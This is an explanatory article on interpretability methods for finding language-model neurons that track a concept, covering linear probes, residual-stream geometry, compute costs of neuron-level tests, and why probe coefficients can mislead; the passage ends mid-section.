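# From a linear probe to single neurons: searching a large model for neurons that track a concept

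## What a linear probe shows, and why it does not name a neuron

A linear probe is a linear classifier or linear regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a labelled property of the input. In language models, probes have recovered the tense of a verb, the language of a document and the latitude of a city. When a probe succeeds, the property can be read from the activations at that point in the model. This does not show which parts of the model computed the property or whether any later part depends on it.

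Neurons, the small units within a language model, are an obvious place to look for those parts. There are far too many to study each one carefully, so some researchers compare the probe's weights with each neuron's weights and test only the closest matches. The structure of a transformer, the standard design for large language models, explains why this comparison makes sense and why the probe's weights alone don't identify the neurons.

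### The residual stream and the neurons

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, this vector has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The vector then passes through many layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately.

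*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking a linear projection of the vector as its input and adding its result back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds something to it.

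The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and each consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. In the older design, one neuron computes

a = σ(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the residual-stream vector, rescaled by a normalisation step. The vector w_in holds the neuron's input weights, b is a constant, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result a is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the stream, where w_out is the vector of its output weights. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant. Both w_in and w_out have as many entries as the residual stream, so each is a direction in the same space as the stream, which the weight comparison requires.

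Llama models use a gated version of the neuron, with two reading vectors in place of one:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

Swish, also known as SiLU, is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron again adds a multiple of a single output vector to the stream. Its two reading vectors and its output vector are called "gate", "up" and "down" after the weight matrices that store them. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) showed that the activation is large and positive when x points strongly along both reading vectors, and large and negative when x points strongly along the gate vector and against the up vector. In the negative case, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, so the sign of either one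 alone means little. They also found that in many neurons the gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles. A neuron in a Llama model can therefore read two different directions, and a search that checks only one of them can miss a match.

### What a probe measures

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, give a clear example of a probe on the residual stream. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2 and, for each layer, saved the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix A with one row per place. A second matrix Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes. They then fitted a ridge regression:

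Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The term ‖Y − AW‖² is the squared error of the predictions. The term λ‖W‖² penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its training data, and cross-validation sets the strength λ. Ŵ has one column for latitude and one for longitude, each with as many entries as the stream has dimensions. Each column is a probe direction, and its dot product with a new place's activation vector gives the predicted coordinate.

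On places held out of its training data, the linear probe on the 70B model explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates. A more flexible nonlinear probe explained only slightly more, 93%. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the linear probe explained only 36%.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe one way such a number could mislead. If the model does not represent latitude and has only a yes-or-no feature for membership in each country, a probe could add up these features, weighting each by its country's latitude, and place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would score well, but it would have learned the geography from the researchers' labels. To test for this, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a target's true location than the target's own predicted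 position is, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the withheld countries. A probe that relied only on country membership should have done much worse. They note, however, that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that do not follow national borders could still produce this result.

Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information can be decoded. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that later layers may never use the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to what vision transformers used when counting objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the image patches that contained objects,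 but those patches had no causal influence on the answer. The patches did influence the answer in the middle layers, where the probe could barely read the count.

Language models show something similar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers ranked these features by how well they aligned with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on probe alignment. How the probe is fitted also matters. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without a penalty on their weights decoded the target, but interventions along their directions failed. Ridge probes were largely faithful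 when the researchers chose λ by how well interventions worked. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression but tuned λ for prediction, so this result does not establish that their directions are faithful.

A neuron whose input weights point along the probe's latitude direction would add a different kind of evidence. The probe direction depends on labels supplied by a researcher, whereas the neuron's weights come from the model's own training, which in a base model like those Gurnee and Tegmark studied rewards only next-token prediction. The model itself would then contain a unit whose activation varies with the quantity the probe measures. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and makes use of these features. That seems right about learning, but the weights alone are less conclusive about use, because a neuron can respond to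 latitude while its output hardly affects any prediction. Testing whether the model uses the neuron requires intervening on it.

### Why a large coefficient does not point to a neuron

A latitude probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coefficients, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. Some authors call these coordinates neurons or units, but each is one entry in a running sum, to which every earlier attention layer and every neuron in every earlier MLP layer can add. No single hidden unit of the model corresponds to a coordinate, so if the largest coefficient is number 2,317, that doesn't show that a "neuron 2,317" encodes latitude.

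There is a deeper problem as well, which is that the coordinates are to a large extent arbitrary. Everything that reads from or writes to the stream does so through a weight matrix. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021, one could therefore rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to every matrix that touches it, and have a model that behaves identically. The normalisation step does not spoil the argument in Llama-style models: *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, sets out how RMSNorm, the kind of normalisation these models use, commutes with rotations. (Any separate scaling of the coordinates can go into the neighbouring weight matrices first.)

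If R is the rotation, the activation matrix A becomes AR, and the ridge formula gives new weights RᵀŴ. The predictions are ARRᵀŴ, which equals AŴ because RRᵀ is the identity. The rotation therefore changes the individual coefficients but leaves the model and the probe's predictions the same. For example, in two dimensions, a probe direction of (1, 0) puts all its weight on one coordinate. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), which puts equal weight on both.

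Neurons do not allow this freedom, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead. The layer's function therefore depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along, and those axes are the neurons. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. It makes individual neurons reasonable candidates for having their own meanings.

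*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of axes can matter in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that could reproduce the model's handling of subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents are" against "the parent is". The sets made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of coordinates of the MLP layers' output, which is what those layers add to the stream. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

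However, the coordinates of a trained model's residual stream are not completely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. They rotated a trained model of 200 million parameters and found almost no change in its performance, so the rotation argument holds for the finished model. Something in training must therefore favour certain axes. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In a model of only 12 million parameters, the effect disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

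This effect on meaning appears to be small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched coordinates between pairs of separately trained models and measured how well the matched coordinates agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference appeared in all 12 pairs, but the best rotation the researchers found did far better than either. They suggest, but do not test, that a coordinate which receives most of its input from a handful of MLP neurons may inherit their tuning. Even if so, a large probe coefficient would lead to those neurons only through their output weights.

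### Polysemantic neurons and the two kinds of probe

Even in a privileged basis, a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that a person would recognise. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more features than it has dimensions stores them along overlapping directions, so that features share neurons. The overlap causes interference, because activity that belongs to one feature affects the readout of another.

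In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the open Pythia models at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many neurons each fired for a large collection of unrelated word sequences, and identifying a phrase such as "social security" took a combination of neurons. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property, such as whether the text is Python code. They did not call these neurons monosemantic (responsive to exactly one feature) because no available method could establish that conclusively.

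Unlike the latitude probe, the probes of Gurnee and colleagues were trained on the activations of the neurons in one MLP layer, taken just after the nonlinearity. Each coefficient of such a probe corresponds to one neuron. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons, and those neurons are the candidates for the search. With k = 1, it picks a single neuron. Neurons can also be ranked by the coefficients of an ordinary, dense probe, but that ranking has its own pitfalls.

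A linear probe on the residual stream gives a direction rather than a list of neurons. We can compare that direction with the input and output weights of neurons in any layer, because those weights lie in the same space. Rotating the stream changes the probe's individual coefficients, but it turns the probe direction and every neuron's weight vectors together, so the angles between them stay the same.

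## What it costs to test every neuron in a large model

Comparing weights is a useful shortcut only if testing every neuron directly takes a lot of compute, which depends on the size of the model and what the test involves.

The Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied have between 12,288 neurons (Pythia 70M) and 524,288 (Pythia 6.9B). Llama-2-7B has 352,256 neurons (32 layers of 11,008), and Llama-2-70B has 2,293,760 (80 layers of 28,672). Llama-2-7B has fewer neurons than Pythia 6.9B because each of its gated neurons has three weight vectors instead of two. These vectors contain about 4.3 billion parameters in both Llama-2-7B and Pythia 6.9B, and about 56 billion of the 69 billion parameters in Llama-2-70B.

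The estimates below are for Llama-2-70B and a test set of 10,000 tokens. Running one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. A pass over the whole test set therefore takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is 3.5 seconds of work for a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. (The model's weights fill about 140 GB at two bytes each, so in practice several GPUs would share the work. The times here are totals across all of them.)

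### Correlating each neuron with the label

The simplest test is to run the labelled texts through the model and calculate how closely each neuron's activation follows the label. For n tokens with activations a and labels y, the correlation is

r = (nΣay − ΣaΣy) / √[(nΣa² − (Σa)²)(nΣy² − (Σy)²)]

Everything on the right-hand side is a running total, so a program can update the totals as each token goes through the model and then discard the activations. The sweep therefore requires one pass over the data. Each neuron needs three totals of its own (Σa, Σa² and Σay), so the sweep uses about 28 MB of memory at four bytes per number.

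Storing every activation instead would take 2,293,760 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or about 46 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Some statistics need the individual values. For example, the rank correlation that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for their neurons compares the order of the activations with the order of the labels. Even for these statistics, the program can run all the tokens through one layer at a time and hold only about 0.6 GB of activations at once.

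Correlating every neuron in a 70-billion-parameter model with a label is therefore cheap.

### Fitting probes to groups of neurons

Testing neurons one by one can miss a concept that is spread across several of them. Fitting a probe to every possible group would address this, but the number of groups grows very quickly with group size. Llama-2-70B has 2.6 trillion pairs of neurons. A single layer has 411 million pairs, 3.9 trillion triples and about 10³¹ groups of eight.

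Pairs are more manageable than this suggests, at least for linear regression. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of two neurons with the label and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the share of variance that the pair explains is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Once the correlations between neurons are known, no separate fitting is necessary. Calculating all of them takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or a few minutes of GPU time. But the whole model has 2 × 10¹⁸ triples of neurons, and a program that scored a billion every second would need more than 60 years to score them all.

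Choosing the best group of k neurons is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Gurnee and colleagues therefore prefiltered the neurons, using a quick test to discard most of them before running a slow one. For each neuron, they took its average activation on tokens with the feature and subtracted its average on tokens without it. They kept the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest differences and trained probes only on those. In Pythia 6.9B, this removed 15 out of every 16 neurons.

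Optimal sparse probing, the most demanding method tested, uses an algorithm that can prove it has found the best group of neurons without trying every group. It was run on only the top 50 neurons with a limit of 60 seconds, which it often reached for larger groups. It averaged 53 seconds in the comparison, while ranking neurons by the difference in means took 0.3 seconds and was nearly as accurate.

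This kind of prefilter scores each neuron alone, so it can miss neurons that are useful only in combination with others. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus some unrelated signal, and another neuron carries only the unrelated signal. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, but the filter would discard the second neuron because it has no correlation with the concept.

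### Ablating neurons one at a time

Correlations do not show whether the model uses a neuron. The direct test is ablation, in which researchers fix the neuron's activation at zero, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Each neuron needs its own pass over the data, so the total for Llama-2-70B is

2,293,760 × 10,000 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ operations

This takes about 93 days on one GPU. Ablating a neuron doesn't change the outputs of earlier layers, so saving those outputs and recomputing only the later layers would roughly halve the time. The full sweep takes about 33 hours for Llama-2-7B, which has fewer neurons and needs much less compute per forward pass.

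The time this takes depends as much on the size of the test set as on the size of the model. If the 39,585 place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset average four tokens each, ablating every neuron in Llama-2-70B on all of them would take about four years of GPU time.

Some experiments require even more runs because they treat the same neuron at each token position as a separate component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such components for a single 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. By the arithmetic above, testing all of them would take one GPU about 30 years.

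Ablating neurons in groups can reduce the number of runs. Kramár and colleagues intervened on many random subsets of components, then compared the average effect of the subsets that contained a given component with the average for those that did not. The method relies on the effects of separate components roughly adding up. It beat testing components one at a time, but a gradient-based method did better.

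### Estimating every ablation from a gradient

Let M be some measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word, and let a be a neuron's activation. Changing the activation to a′ changes M by approximately

ΔM ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

The derivative ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M responds to a very small change in the activation. The formula assumes this rate stays constant from a to a′. For an ablation, a′ is zero, so the estimated effect is −a × ∂M/∂a.

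Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds this derivative for every neuron in one backward pass. Researchers often take a′ from a second, contrasting prompt instead of setting it to zero. They call the exact experiment activation patching and the gradient estimate attribution patching. The estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many neurons the model has. For 10,000 tokens in Llama-2-70B, it takes roughly 10 seconds of GPU time, compared with three months for the exact sweep.

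The estimate fails when the response is strongly curved. Suppose a neuron's activation, a, determines a probability through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). At an activation of 6, the probability is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so the gradient predicts that ablating the neuron will lower the probability by about 0.015. Ablation actually lowers it to 0.5, a drop more than 30 times larger.

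Kramár and colleagues found this kind of failure mainly in attention layers, but they also described a second kind that affects neurons as well. A neuron can influence the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the neuron's true effect is 0.1. An error that turns the −0.9 into −1.0 makes the neuron appear to do nothing. To reduce this cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, this greatly improved the ranking of the most important neurons that the plain estimate had missed. Llama-2-70B would need 80 backward passes, which would take about five minutes.

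Published measurements of the error in attribution patching's estimates vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate.

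According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and the curvature of the component itself predicts it poorly. They corrected for this by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which for a single neuron is ½(a′ − a)² × ∂²M/∂a². This removed 56–67% of the error for neurons measured before their nonlinearity but only 2–7% for neurons measured after it. They attribute the small gain to the response being nearly linear from that point on. If so, the gradient should be a fairly good guide for neurons as defined here.

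Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) provide the most direct evidence on neurons in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They compared gradient estimates with exact patching in individual MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, which have 14,336 neurons each. They then replaced the largest estimates with exact measurements until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. This took 32 measurements for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for working out which of two people a sentence refers to, and 5,664, or about 40% of the layer, for recalling facts.

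The researchers also found that the errors on a single prompt mostly have the same sign, which allows a correction that takes little computing time. They measured a small sample of neurons exactly, took the median error and shifted the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by that amount. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this took one to two seconds per layer and reduced the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

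However, a search for candidates only needs to rank the important neurons near the top of the list, not estimate every neuron accurately. Both approaches recovered the ten most influential neurons almost perfectly. This is encouraging, although Zhang and colleagues tested only three layers per model and used controlled language tasks.

Researchers can easily catch false positives by measuring the exact effect of ablating the top candidates. Doing this for 1,000 neurons in Llama-2-70B takes about an hour of GPU time. Neurons that the gradient wrongly ranks low are the bigger problem, because nobody tests them. Kramár and colleagues suggest intervening on random subsets of the remaining neurons to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking missed.

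Some more accurate gradient methods lose much of the saving in compute. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over several points between a and a′. Arora and colleagues ran it with 10 backward passes and found that RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinearities with linear approximations and needs only one pass, did better in almost all their tests. Applying integrated gradients to each component separately takes far more compute. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of models with 8 billion parameters or more, and such models have far fewer heads than neurons.

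### Reading examples for each neuron

None of these methods describes what a neuron responds to, so researchers usually look at the passages of text that activate it most strongly. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 38,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work, to do this for every neuron in Llama-2-70B.

A language model could do the reading instead. At 20 passages of 50 tokens per neuron, it would process 2.3 billion tokens. A model the size of Llama-2-70B would need about nine days of GPU time for this, not counting the time to write descriptions. That is a tenth of the GPU time for the ablation sweep, because each neuron requires 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

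Finding the passages also takes computing time. Gurnee and colleagues charted the responses of one Pythia 70M neuron to 300 million tokens of text. Running that much text through Llama-2-70B would take about 29 hours of GPU time, although a single run could collect passages for every neuron.

Their polysemantic neuron also shows why reading a few examples can mislead. "Prime factors" was among the phrases that activated it, but 16 of the 20 strongest activations they found in 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples could easily have concluded that the neuron detects a German word fragment.

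### How the weight search compares

The weight search takes one dot product between the probe direction and each of a neuron's weight vectors. For Llama-2-70B this means

2,293,760 neurons × 3 vectors × 8,192 numbers ≈ 56 billion multiplications

Processing a single token takes about 69 billion operations. Cosine similarity also requires the length of each weight vector. Computing the lengths takes about as many operations as computing the dot products, but researchers need to do it only once per model and can reuse the results for every probe. At the speed assumed here, the arithmetic takes less than a millisecond, so in practice loading the weights takes most of the time.

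The probe also requires labelled examples, and the model must be run on them to collect the activations. This takes far more computing than the search that follows.

| Test of all neurons in Llama-2-70B | Operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Weight search, given a trained probe | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | under a millisecond |
| Correlation with a label, 10,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 seconds |
| Gradient attribution, 10,000 tokens | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | about 10 seconds |
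| A model of the same size reading 1,000 tokens per neuron | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 9 days |
| A separate ablation of each neuron, 10,000 tokens | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 93 days |

On these figures, ablating every neuron separately is possible but inconvenient. A group with 100 GPUs could finish in about a day, though few researchers would use that much compute on one concept. A small laboratory could run the same sweep on a 7-billion-parameter model. The sweep becomes impractical when the test set is large or when each token position is treated separately. At this scale, it is also impractical to have people read examples for every neuron or to test every group of three or more neurons.

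Correlation and gradient attribution can also cover the whole model in seconds, so the different information that the weight search provides is a better reason to use it than its speed. A correlation shows that a neuron's activation varies with latitude, but not whether the neuron reads the direction that the probe found. Gradient attribution identifies neurons that affect a particular output, so it needs prompts on which latitude changes the answer, and even then many of the neurons it finds may have nothing to do with latitude. The weight search needs no such prompts, and it shows whether a neuron's connections align with the probed direction. Since all three methods are fast, researchers can run them together and save the exact ablations for neurons that rank highly on more than one list.

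## Ranking neurons by probe coefficients, and why the ranking can mislead

The weight search starts from a probe on the residual stream. An older, more direct approach trains the probe on the neurons' activations, so that each coefficient belongs to one neuron, and takes the neurons with the largest coefficients as candidates. This is easy to do, but a coefficient only describes how the probe uses a neuron alongside all the others. The candidates can therefore include neurons that don't respond to the concept at all and leave out neurons that track it closely.

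### Rules for choosing neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons by their coefficients in translation and language models built from LSTMs, a recurrent design that was common before transformers. What they call neurons are the entries of the LSTM's hidden state, about 2,000 in the translation models. They recorded these activations for the words of 20,000 sentences and trained a logistic regression to predict labels such as each word's part of speech. The training minimised

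−Σ log P(label | activations) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the probe's coefficients. The λ₁ term, known as the lasso or L1 penalty, pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. The λ₂ term is the ridge penalty, which tends to share weight among neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Using both at once is known as an elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups.

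An earlier method sorted the neurons for a single label by the absolute value of their coefficients. For a set of labels, it took the top neurons that together made up a small percentage of each label's total weight, then raised the percentage in steps, adding new neurons to the list each time. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, noticed that this gives every label an equal share of the places. If one label depends on ten neurons and another on two, the top ten places contain five for each label, and three of the second label's five are unimportant. They instead sorted neurons by their average absolute coefficient across the labels.

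Some of the top neurons were easy to interpret. Nine of the ten words that most activated one neuron were names of months (the tenth was "presidential"). Another neuron was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense verbs.

To check the ranking as a whole, Dalvi and colleagues set most of the activations to zero and ran the same probe again. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all the neurons, 69.8% with only the top 10% and 15.8% with only the bottom 10%. This test is partly circular, because neurons with small coefficients contribute little to that probe's output whatever information they carry. When the researchers trained a new probe on each group, the top 10% reached 89.1% and the bottom 10% reached 80.6%. The ranking had some value, but the neurons at the bottom still held most of the information.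 (Giving each word its most common tag already scores 91.6%, so the probe may have relied heavily on the identity of the word.)

Gurnee and colleagues compared several rules for selecting MLP neurons in the Pythia models. They also checked that individual neurons are worth ranking. In the early layers of Pythia-1B, the best single neurons identified compound words more accurately than the best of a set of random combinations of neurons.

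The simplest of their rules is the mean difference, which they also used as a prefilter. The F-statistic adjusts this for how much each neuron varies by dividing the variance between the two classes by the variance within them. Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect a neuron that takes middling values when the concept is present and either high or low values when it is absent, even if the two averages are equal. However, a linear probe on that neuron alone could make little use of this relationship.

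The remaining rules involve training a probe on many neurons. The L1 rule fits one dense probe with a lasso penalty and ranks the neurons by absolute coefficient. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest coefficients, refits the probe on the rest, and repeats until k neurons remain. Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best group of k neurons. For every rule, the researchers then trained a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons, so differences in the scores reflect the choice of neurons.

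They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The results below are averages over more than 100 features and seven models, using the best layer for each combination. This comparison did not include adaptive thresholding.

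| Rule | F1, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| L1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

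The L1 coefficients did worst of the five real rules at choosing a single neuron and best at choosing eight. They overtook the mean difference at k = 3. This makes sense because the dense probe weights each neuron by what it adds to the others, which helps when the final probe will use several neurons together but not when it will use only one. The mean difference scores each neuron alone, so it is well suited to finding one good neuron, but at k = 8 it may choose eight neurons that all carry the same information.

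The gaps between the rules are small, and the prefilter probably made them smaller. It would have removed most neurons with a large coefficient and no mean difference, so we can learn little from the comparison about how often such neurons would top a coefficient ranking over a whole layer.

They recommend the mean difference when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when a researcher needs a guarantee. They also suggest using a fast rule to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal method to verify and improve the choice.

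### Neurons that cancel noise

The mean-difference prefilter would discard a neuron that only helps to cancel noise in another neuron. A ranking by coefficients can instead put such a neuron at the top. The pair of neurons from the earlier example can be written as

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

where s is the concept and n is unrelated activity. The best linear probe has weights of 1 and −1, so a ranking by absolute coefficient would put the two neurons level, although x₂ contains no information about the concept. If the second neuron's activation were n/10 instead, it would need a weight of −10 and would come first.

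Superposition could easily lead a probe to give a large weight to a neuron that doesn't track the concept. Suppose one neuron in a language model fires both on Python code and on words in capital letters, while a second fires only on capital letters. If capitals are equally common in code and in other text, the second neuron can't distinguish the two on its own. A probe for Python code would still give it a large negative weight, because subtracting its activation cancels the first neuron's response to capitals. Someone reading the ranking might wrongly conclude that the second neuron responds to the absence of code.

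Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, analysed this problem in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on recordings from many electrodes or locations in the brain and then often interpret the weights as a map of where the relevant activity occurs. In one of their examples, a classifier has to distinguish two conditions using two channels. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is zero in both. Within each condition, the covariance matrix of the channels is

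[ 1.02 −0.30 ]
[ −0.30 0.15 ]

The negative entries mean that x₂ tends to fall when the noise in x₁ rises. The optimal weights for distinguishing the conditions are the inverse of this matrix times the difference in means, (3, 0). These weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel that carries no information about the condition gets twice the weight of the one that does. This is not a fitting error, since x₁ + 2x₂ had a correlation of 0.92 with the condition in their simulated data, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone.

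Such large weights also recur across datasets. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distracting signal overlapped with the signal of interest in some channels and appeared without it in others. Every kind of classifier they tried consistently put large weights on channels that contained only the distractor. They point out that a significance test would have found these weights reliably different from zero. So if a probe retrained on new data ranks the same neuron first, that is not evidence that the neuron responds to the concept.

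### Copies and differences in scale

Suppose ten neurons have identical activations and the best prediction requires a total weight of 1 on them. The probe makes the same predictions however it splits this weight, so the penalty determines the split. Putting all the weight on one neuron gives a ridge penalty of λ × 1² = λ, while putting 0.1 on each gives λ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.1λ. Ridge regression therefore splits the weight equally, and each neuron gets a coefficient of only 0.1. A neuron outside this group that adds only weak evidence would rank above all ten if its coefficient were 0.2.

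The lasso penalty adds up absolute values, so it is 1 for either arrangement, and with exact copies the lasso can return either one. With near-copies, it tends to keep the neuron that fits the training data slightly better and set the other coefficients to zero. This can hide nine good candidates, and a different sample of text may lead it to keep a different neuron. An elastic net shares the weight more evenly, but each copy then gets a smaller coefficient than it would have alone.

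Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had a related difficulty working in the opposite direction, describing neurons in image models as weighted sums of concepts. They found that using an almost entirely lasso penalty to get down to about five concepts per neuron was difficult and gave unstable results, so they used the coefficients only to shortlist concepts. At each step, their program took the ten available concepts with the largest weights, tried adding each one to the explanation, refitted the small model and kept the best. The same approach would work for choosing neurons, because refitting shows whether a candidate adds anything to those already chosen.

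Coefficients also depend on the scale of the activations. If one neuron's activation runs from 0 to 0.1 and another's runs from 0 to 1, the first needs a coefficient ten times as large to have the same effect on the prediction. But a penalty discourages large coefficients, so under a strong one the probe may barely use the first neuron, and its coefficient can end up smaller than the other's. LSTM hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, which limits the problem in the models that Dalvi and colleagues studied, but the activations of MLP neurons in a transformer have no upper limit.

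The usual remedy is to standardise the activations before fitting the probe, by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts the coefficients on a comparable scale, but a neuron can still get a large weight just for cancelling noise in another. In the example of x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, if s and n are independent and have equal variance, the weights after standardising are 1.41 and −1, so x₂, which carries no signal, still gets a weight 71% of the size of x₁'s.

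The mean difference has the opposite bias, since a neuron with large activations can have a large difference in means even if its activations in the two classes overlap heavily. The F-statistic corrects for this. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, the two scored almost the same, which suggests that scale made little difference. But the prefilter had already removed most neurons with small activations, so it could have hidden an effect of scale.

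### From reading vector to pattern

A probe's weight vector is a recipe for reading the concept from the activations. Haufe and colleagues distinguish this reading vector, which they call an extraction filter, from the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the concept shows up in each channel. For a concept that many neurons represent, the pattern lists how much each neuron's activation changes when the concept changes. They proved that, for a linear probe with a single output ŝ = w · x, the pattern is

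a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

Here w is the reading vector and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Dividing by Var(ŝ) only changes the overall scale, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

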